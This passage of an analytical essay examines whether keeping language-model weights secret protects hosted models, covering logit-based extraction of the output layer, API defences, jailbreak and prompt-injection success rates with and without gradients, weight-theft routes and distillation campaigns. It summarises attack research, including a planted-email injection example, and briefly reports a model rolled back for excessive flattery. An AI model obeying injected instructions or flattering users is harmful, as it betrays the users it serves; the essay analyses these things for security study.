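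The output layer contains roughly 2% of LLaMA 7B's weights, but only 0.4% of LLaMA 65B's (about 262 million). The share shrinks because doubling a model's width only doubles the size of its output layer, while the rest of the model grows much faster. The attack therefore recovers the smallest fraction of weights from the largest and most valuable models.

### Defences and what they cost customers

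The simplest defence is to remove logit bias from the API, but customers use it for purposes such as keeping a model's output in a required format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses and block the attack. A company could also let customers use logit bias or logprobs but not both in one query, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive.

Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt is harder than it sounds. An attacker can open many accounts, so the company would have to track queries across all its customers, which creates a privacy risk. Basing the limit on the model's width would also let anyone who discovered the limit work out the width.

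A developer could instead change the model by splitting the output layer into two parts, with a nonlinear function between them and a middle stage larger than the vocabulary. This would block the attack, which depends on W having fewer columns than rows. For LLaMA 7B, the second part alone would need more than a billion weights, compared with 131 million for the present layer. A less demanding option is to add fake dimensions to a finished model and feed them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

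Adding noise to the logits is the defence later researchers have studied most closely, and it is hard to get right. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, explain why the obvious versions fail. If the noise is fresh for every query, an attacker can repeat each prompt and average it away, which took about 40 repetitions in their tests. If the noise is the same for every prompt, it barely changes the rank. They also tried sorting the noise to match the order of the logits, so that the most likely token would stay on top, but on the open model Mistral-7B the sorted noise alone revealed the width.

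This defense generates noise from the model's last internal vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated responses doesn't remove it, but different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Stretching the logits before adding the noise helps preserve the order of the tokens. The defense held up against every attack tested, with little loss of quality. It is also closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding the width is, because the method can be public as long as the key stays secret.

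Noise may protect the layer better than it protects the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added independent noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The attack found the correct width at every noise level tested, including noise about as large as the logits themselves, but the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. Any loss of quality from the noise would affect every customer, and even a small loss seems hard to justify just to hide the width.

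OpenAI chose a milder remedy. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, the company stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs that the API reports. Customers could still use both features, but they could no longer use logit bias to expose hidden values through the logprobs. This blocks the cheap attack but not the slower search that works without logprobs. Google also changed its API, but Carlini and colleagues say only that the change prevents the attack or makes it more expensive.

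### Why the attack stops at one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below. Counting independent columns works because the step from the last internal vector to the logits is a single matrix multiplication. The layers below also contain nonlinear functions, so their outputs are not weighted sums of a fixed set of columns.

Khilar argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle. He built a toy model with one nonlinear layer below the output layer and looked for changes to its weights that would leave every output the same. In one of the layer's two matrices, he could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom. He could also add pairs of units that cancel each other out, which changes the layer's size without changing any output. An attacker who sees only outputs could not tell these versions apart.

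Khilar's argument is sound for the toy model, but the figure of 1,792 comes from how he set the model up. The inputs to the layer varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, so weights that act on the other 56 can never affect the output, and 56/64 of 2,048 is 1,792. This freedom would be much smaller in a real model whose internal vectors use nearly all the available directions. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic models. An attacker who wants a working copy also loses little by missing weights that never affect the output.

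Another line of research tries to build a working copy of a model without recovering its weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, consider a much larger table than Q. Each row stands for the beginning of a text, each group of columns stands for a possible continuation, and the entries are the logits for the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) had proposed that such tables have approximately low rank in real models, which means that the rows for a modest number of beginnings nearly determine the rest. Golowich and colleagues prove that when the approximation is good enough, an efficient algorithm can query the model's logits and build a second model that behaves almost identically.

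The approximation is "good enough" for their proof only if its error falls quickly as the rank increases. In the real model they measured, which has about a billion weights, the error fell roughly with the 0.1 power of the rank, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times larger. However, when they ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories, the copy wrote readable but slightly odd sentences.

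This is a theoretical advance, but it doesn't yet threaten large commercial models in practice. It also needs complete lists of logits, which commercial APIs don't provide. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a way to recover a second layer of a production language model through its API.

### Which interfaces still expose the scores

Whether anyone could repeat the 2024 attack today depends on the model. OpenAI's newest models do not return logprobs, apart from some of the cheaper ones, and support varies across the earlier GPT-5 series. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned logprobs with reasoning off, but that requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed with a server error. They report that other models in the series did not return logprobs at all. These are customers' own tests,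 and some results changed within the thread, so they may reflect technical faults more than policy.

OpenAI still documents logit bias, which is all the slower search strictly needs. But the search relies on the model always choosing the highest-scoring token, and OpenAI no longer allows custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker would have to repeat each query many times to average out the randomness. If a model's hidden reasoning also differs between queries, so does the internal vector behind the first visible token. The attacker can then no longer collect a complete list of logits piece by piece, because the pieces belong to different vectors.

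Google moved in the opposite direction for a while, announcing logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Finlayson and colleagues seem to have missed this, since they wrote that October that OpenAI was the only major provider to offer logprobs. Google Cloud's reference page lists settings for logprobs, but a developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return any, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

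The newest models from both companies therefore seem to reveal less than some older or cheaper ones. Smaller providers may reveal much more. vLLM, a popular program for running models, can return any number of logits, so a company that uses it to host a private model might expose all of them without realising it.

### What the scores reveal about the input

An attacker who has recovered the output layer can use it with a complete list of logits for a prompt to solve for the prompt's last internal vector, g(p), again except for the unknown matrix G. In the toy model, this gives (0.8, 0.4) for the third prompt. Because g(p) depends on everything in the prompt, the logits may contain information that the model's reply does not.

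In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple measured how much a model's logits reveal about a picture it has been shown. They showed three open models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers to guess other facts about the picture from the logits for that word. The two highest logits, for "Yes" and "No", revealed little beyond how blurred or noisy the picture was. With several dozen logits, the classifiers could often guess the object's size and material, even when the question had not mentioned them.

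Classifiers given only the top 20 logits, the number that an attacker could see through several commercial APIs, identified the object's shape 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. They identified its colour 36% to 56% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. These results somewhat overstate the classifiers' ability, because the question always named the shape and often the colour. Size is a fairer test, and the classifiers identified it 66% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse on the rest of the scene. In ordinary photographs, they correctly judged whether a person was present only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

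A classifier trained on about 5,000 queries did nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset, and even 100 queries gave results better than chance. An attacker can therefore exploit the leak with few queries, but the leak is fairly weak at 20 logits.

This leak could also expose a user, whereas extracting the output layer takes something from the company that owns the model. The danger arises when one person supplies the picture and another sees the logits, for example if an app answers questions about private photographs and reports how confident it is. A customer who sends their own picture already has anything the logits could reveal about it. When the two are different people, limiting access to logits protects users' privacy as well as the company's secrets.

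## Whether hidden weights make a hosted model harder to attack

The safety argument for secrecy, as Carlini and colleagues put it, is that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Applied to weights, it has three steps:

1. Someone with a model's weights can calculate exactly how a change to the input would change the output.
2. This makes it easier to find inputs that cause the hosted model to misbehave.
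3. Keeping the weights confidential therefore protects the model's users.

The first claim is a mathematical fact. The other two depend on how well attackers do without the weights.

Whom confidential weights might protect depends on the kind of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as hidden text in an email telling an AI assistant to forward the user's private files. Confidential weights could protect users from these attacks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so confidential weights would mostly protect third parties, if they protect anyone.

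### What the weights add

The most useful thing an attacker can compute from the weights is a gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. Suppose a tiny model takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs x²y. At x = 2 and y = 3, the output is 12 and the gradient is (12, 4). Raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.12, while raising y by the same amount adds only 0.04, so an attacker who wants a larger output should mainly change x. In a language model, the output might be the probability that the model complies with a request it should refuse. A prompt of 20 tokens enters LLaMA 7B as 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient for all of them with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model.

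*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that the weights also let an attacker edit the model's parameters or alter its internal vectors while it runs. But those changes affect just the attacker's own copy. The attacker can carry only a prompt over to the company's version, so only gradients matter for attacks on the hosted model.

Gradients are of limited help in attacking language models, because they describe the effect of tiny changes and a prompt can change only by whole tokens. The attacker has to use the gradient as a rough guide and test many candidates. One well-known attack tests 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

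### Attacks built on open models

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can use gradients from an open-weight model to build a prompt that may also work on the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that prompts built on open models also worked on closed commercial ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports high success rates when prompts built on the open models Llama 2 or Vicuna were tried on other models, including GPT-3.5. If this always worked, hiding the weights would offer very little protection, because attackers could use any open model instead.

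Transferring attacks from open models to hosted ones seems to work less well on later models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) follows Zou and colleagues' setup with a stronger attack, again built on Vicuna. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) likewise describes gradient-built prompts as transferring poorly to defended targets.

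Images are different because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that alters images so that a model interprets them as something the attacker chose. The attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, and it did not need either model's weights.

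Attackers can also practice on an open model without using its gradients. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that prompts refined against a single open model worked "at high rates" on closed frontier models. Transfer between open models was less even, and many prompts developed on the smaller ones failed on the largest.

### Comparing attacks with and without gradients

The ideal experiment would give one group of attackers a closed model's weights and another group only its API. Only the developer could run it, and no developer appears to have published such a comparison.

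Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide a partial substitute. They tried 19 attacks on six models, using 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as successful if any attempt within a fixed budget worked. Some attacks used prompts built with the gradients of an open model. Others disguised the request with a template or had another language model rewrite it. The table shows the best result of each type:

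| Target | Plain request (15 tries) | Built with an open model's gradients (15 tries) | Disguised with a template (36 tries) | Rewritten by a language model (80 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 97% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 16% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 44% | 60% | 17% |

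On the two strongest models, the best attack did not use gradients. The 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 came from one gradient-based attack, and the other four did no better than plain requests. The unequal budgets favour the attacks without gradients, but they cannot explain the whole gap, since another template attack reached 38% on GPT-4o with only five tries. Luo and Han also switched off the models' reasoning, so the figures may not match what users would see.

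The table shows that an open model's gradients help little against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's own gradients might help much more. Nasr and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they attacked one defence with and without the target's gradients. They succeeded 96% of the time with the gradients and 98% of the time by training another language model to write the attacks, using only feedback on how well each one worked. An attacker could therefore do without the gradients here, but with both rates so close to 100%, the test could hardly have shown a large advantage for them.

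People can also attack models successfully without gradients. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every test. A popular hosted model has many more users who could try such attacks.

Some researchers still think that having the weights gives an attacker a large advantage. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) argues that attacks without gradients remain less effective, and that companies should therefore prioritize attacks with full access when they test their models. This is good advice even if the advantage is small, because a company already has its own weights and can use them to look for flaws.

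Attackers can also find substitutes for gradients. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) uses the target model's answers to improve an attack, and more capable models were more vulnerable to this method. Logprobs may help too. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that used logprobs from OpenAI's API succeeded 75.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 52.8% for a standard gradient-based attack. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the logprobs may not account for the whole difference.

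Newer models can be much harder to break. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier attack tested on GPT-5 failed completely, and the paper's own attack succeeded 18.67% of the time, compared with 46.67% on GPT-4.1. OpenAI keeps the weights of both models secret, so secrecy cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from better training or filters. Still, *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that prompts generated without access to the target model could also transfer to ChatGPT-5.

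### Time, cost and being watched

Attackers have often broken closed models without seeing the weights, so secrecy clearly does not keep them out. It may still be useful, because most security measures only make attacks harder, just as a bicycle lock is worth having even though a thief with the right tools can cut it.

Secrecy gave one defence against prompt injection limited protection, though the secret was the defence's design and not a model's weights. The defence, MELON, relies on a hidden prompt that attackers do not know about. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

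Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence robust if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. This is a sensible standard for researchers who claim to have solved the problem, but a company can still reasonably want a defence that delays each attacker by a day, provided it does not mistake the delay for a solution.

A better argument for secrecy is that it forces attackers to work where the company can see them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports breaking filters that protect Anthropic's models for $330, using 660,000 queries, and filters that protect OpenAI's for $210, using 800,000. Those prices would deter almost nobody, but a company could notice that many queries, especially if its filters had blocked a large share of them. Someone with a copy of the whole system could do the same work in private and send the company only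 the finished prompt. They would need the filters' weights as well as the main model's, because the filters are separate models.

An attacker can also test prompts in private on an open model, but a prompt that works there may not work on the hosted model. With the hosted model's weights, the attacker could be fairly sure that a prompt that works on a private copy will work on the hosted model too, at least until the company updates it.

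A company that hosts its model can also monitor it and fix problems after release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Monitoring and fixes affect only people who have to use the company's interface, so they don't affect someone who has stolen the weights.

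### How much one stolen layer helps

Most of this advantage disappears if the attacker has only the output layer. To improve a prompt with gradients, an attacker needs to know how the scores change when the input changes. For a small change, this is

change in scores = W · (change in g(p))

where W is the output layer and g(p) is the last internal vector. The attacker knows W, up to symmetry, but cannot calculate how a change to the prompt affects g(p), because that depends on all the hidden layers. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) states the general rule for attackers who know some of a network's layers: they can compute only what depends on the layers they know.

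Carlini and colleagues write that learning a model's output layer appears to have "no immediate practical consequences". They left it to future research to find a use for the layer, such as inferring from changes in it how a company's service for customising models works. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a production model that works better because of a stolen output layer.

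The closest later work uses the model's width but not the layer itself. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to recover hidden prompts from a model's logprobs. An earlier method needed the logprob of every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But since the logprobs all come from the *h* entries of g(p), slightly more than *h* of them usually contain the same information as the full set. They estimated that about 4,600 would be enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Needing fewer logprobs at each step let them use many consecutive tokens of a reply, and on one set of coding prompts for Llama 2 Chat, the share they recovered exactly rose from 17% to 60%. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's text, were much harder to recover.

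Hiding the width would do little to stop this attack. Someone who didn't know GPT-3.5 Turbo's width could collect 10,000 logprobs to be safe, which is still only a tenth as many as before. Restricting logprobs or logit bias would do much more.

Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, reused a recovered output layer. They held it fixed while training the rest of a copy to imitate the original, and report that the copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only about 7% higher than the original's. However, they did not train a comparable copy without the stolen layer, so the experiment cannot show that the layer helped. The original was distilGPT-2, an openly available model with 81 million weights. Its perplexity in their test was 1,826, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. That is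 a poor score, and coming within 7% of it is not much of an achievement.

Recovering the output layer might still be a first step towards recovering the layers below. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) recovered much of the structure of an internal block in small image classifiers. With the replacement block, a classifier agreed with the original more than 92% of the time. But the attack assumed that the attacker could choose the exact vector entering the block and read the exact vector coming out. An API customer can do neither, and knowing the output layer does not help with choosing the input. The number of queries also grows with the square of the block's input width. The attack needed 8,193 queries for a width of 64, and the same formula gives about 34 million for a width of 4,096.

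### The protection from each secret

Hiding a hosted model's width gives it almost no protection against attack. Hiding its output layer probably helps only slightly more, although it would help more if someone found a way to use that layer to extract the next one.

Hiding the full weights makes a hosted model harder to attack, mainly because attackers cannot privately test attacks on the exact model they are targeting. The protection is probably modest for text, where attackers already do well without gradients, and larger for images. It would become more valuable if companies got better at detecting attacks in progress, because attackers would then have more reason to avoid the interface.

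## What stolen weights are worth when outputs can be copied

Attackers can often misuse a hosted model without its weights, but a thief might want the weights for other reasons. The value of keeping weights secret depends partly on how much of the weights' value a rival could get by paying for the model's answers and training its own model on them.

### What a thief gains

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights argues that they deserve special protection because they are the product of nearly everything that is expensive about making a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated that the hardware would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure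 of the weights.

The thief can then use the model without paying its owner or being monitored, and can also remove the model's safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests adjusts the same weights that hold its other abilities. Someone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, which takes far less data and computation than the original training. A thief who takes only the main model's weights can also run it without the company's separate filters. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses of a model without safeguards.

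Studying the weights is probably less rewarding. Banerjee argues that they reveal the architecture but little else about how to build the next model. They do not include the training code, for example, or a record of the experiments that failed. But if a company had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might be able to get research secrets by questioning the model. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of those secrets already.

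Banerjee describes the post as a quick overview but argues persuasively that selling a stolen model might be a poor business. A government that stole one would struggle to match the owner's prices, because it would have fewer chips and a smaller operation. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but not if they could download something nearly as good for free a few months later. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be a better target, especially one that greatly speeds up AI research.

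### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords or finding a copy on a less secure machine. Others involve people and buildings, such as bribing an employee, getting an agent hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking in. One group is specific to AI and includes model extraction and distillation. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible the attacks in this group were.

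Strong passwords don't stop a bribed engineer, so RAND defined its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a whole system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
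| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

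RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have stated publicly which of these levels it meets. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra describes encryption and tighter access controls, but RAND lists both kinds of measure at several levels, so the description doesn't show which level OpenAI meets. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, many developers could not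 count on stopping a disloyal employee, because SL2 is not designed to do that. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### Terabytes from a server, or numbers from an API

The size of the weights gives them some protection. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A closed model of that size, stored at two bytes per parameter, would fill 5.6 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer this in about 12 hours, but a well-run company should notice. A thief who sent only 50 gigabytes a day to avoid attention would need 112 days. Research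 published in January 2026 found that compressing the weights first could shorten a theft from months to days.

A company can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, as RAND recommends at SL4. But those machines also have to send replies to customers. At about four bytes per token, 5.6 terabytes is as much data as 1.4 billion replies of 1,000 tokens each. If a service is popular, a limit high enough for its customers' replies might eventually let a copy of the weights out too. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use.

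Recovering weights through the API is far slower. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models got four new logits per query, so it would need about 33 million queries to collect as many logits as there are weights in LLaMA 7B's output layer. Even if someone found a way to recover the other layers at four weights per query, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 700 billion queries. A company that wants to keep its full weights secret should worry much more about theft from its servers or by its staff than about extraction through its API.

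### Learning from the answers

A rival may not need the weights. Companies keep their weights secret but sell their models' outputs, which are good training data for another model. If a rival can get most of a model's value by training on its outputs, keeping the weights secret protects much less than it seems to.

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and collects its replies. The developer usually filters out bad replies, then trains another model, the student, to predict the rest token by token. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

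Distillation in its original form gives the student more information than training on finished text does. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 90% of the time, "a" 4% of the time and other tokens the rest of the time. The student learns to match all of these probabilities, while a student trained only on the finished text sees only "Paris". Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't return enough information for the original method. A thief with the weights could use that method freely, so stolen weights would also make a better teacher than the API.

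Commercial embedding models are easier to copy, because the API returns the whole vector. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere for less than $300. They trained BERT, an openly available model, on about 8.7 million search queries and web passages until its vector for each text pointed in nearly the same direction as the company's. They estimated that the vectors for these texts cost $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere.

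They then tested how well each model ranked search results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the originals with copies made from the larger version of BERT, when the copies did all the work themselves:

| Model | 17 tests on varied subjects: original | Copy | Two tests close to the training data: original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 52.8 | 47.1 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| OpenAI | 52.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 | 68.8 |

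On the varied subjects, the copies scored about 89% as high as the originals. This is impressive for the price, but a rival might have done better without imitating anyone. Tamber and colleagues mention that other researchers had trained an embedding model from the smaller version of BERT, and it scored 55.1 on a similar set of tests, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. The companies' secret weights apparently gave them little advantage.

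A general-purpose language model is much harder to copy, because it has many more abilities and the student learns mainly from the prompts that someone thought to send. Lambert adds that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so choosing and mixing the data is a research problem.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released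 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
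| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, probably to collect such records. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. These requests included passwords and confidential company documents, so the copying harmed others besides Anthropic.

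Several of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces, which give a student model the steps for solving a problem as well as the answer. Another campaign, in July, targeted OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

In an April memo, the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

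On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

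Large-scale copying quite likely took place. Anthropic describes specific accounts, payment patterns and timings, and says that other companies saw some of the same activity. But outsiders cannot check its logs, and the counts for each accused company may be unreliable because several of them sometimes used the same resellers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that these campaigns explain why Chinese companies have progressed despite the restrictions. Copying of this kind violates Anthropic's terms of service, but whether it is also illegal is a separate question.

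### How much the copying helped

Evidence that companies copied answers does not show that they depend on them. In his February article, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model meaningfully. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though a developer would probably discard much of that.

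The sceptics' main technical argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best on the model's own attempts, so a developer can't simply substitute a teacher's answers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the largest gains now come from this stage and that copied answers mostly give the model a better starting point. Even that starting point is optional, since DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently.

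Beren also compares distillation with the approach of American developers, who pay experts large sums to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and then train on the results. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but copying a model is cheaper and quicker. Beren works at Zyphra, which also distils from other models, so this is not a neutral view. The blog Interconnected similarly predicts that an end to distillation would be only "a temporary setback" for the companies that rely on it.

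In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. It probably still helps a lot when developers train a model for a new field where American models are far ahead, because a first set of good answers gives the training something to build on. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers.

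These arguments are convincing about copied answers, but the companies seem to have wanted more from Claude than answers to copy. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and grade other models' answers. Before this report came out, Beren had named the variety of environments and the reliability of grading among the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. A strong model could therefore help with reinforcement learning, the stage that is supposed to limit distillation. Lambert doubts that using Claude as a grader made much difference, because the numbers he had seen were small and such grading is messy.

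The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy seems too strong. Billions of tokens is a small amount for model training, and Lambert's estimate for two companies was far higher. The companies still had to build a capable student model and run their own reinforcement learning. But distillation clearly saves them time and money, though outsiders can't say how much unless they retrain the same models without the copied answers.

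Even a moderate benefit from copying outputs matters for the secrecy of weights, because a rival can learn useful behaviour from far fewer queries than it would need to recover the weights themselves. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are less than one four-thousandth of the 700 billion queries in the hypothetical extraction of a whole model.

### Three months behind

A second objection to guarding weights is that similar ones will soon be free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. If a thief needs several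 months to steal a model and get it running, downloading an open-weight model instead may be nearly as good.

The gap between open and closed models is larger on some measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests may better show how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

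This objection also overlaps with the first. Several of the companies behind the leading open-weight models have been accused of distillation. If distillation brought their models closer to the frontier, a three-month gap partly reflects how well they copied, and it could widen if closed developers stopped them. The sceptics would expect it to widen only a little. Lambert points out that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too early for distilling Claude Fable 5 to have contributed much to them.

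### What only the weights provide

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those nobody has thought to test. Distillation means training a different model on the original's outputs, and that model may fail where the original succeeds. A thief might also prefer the weights because stealing them requires no skill at training a model.

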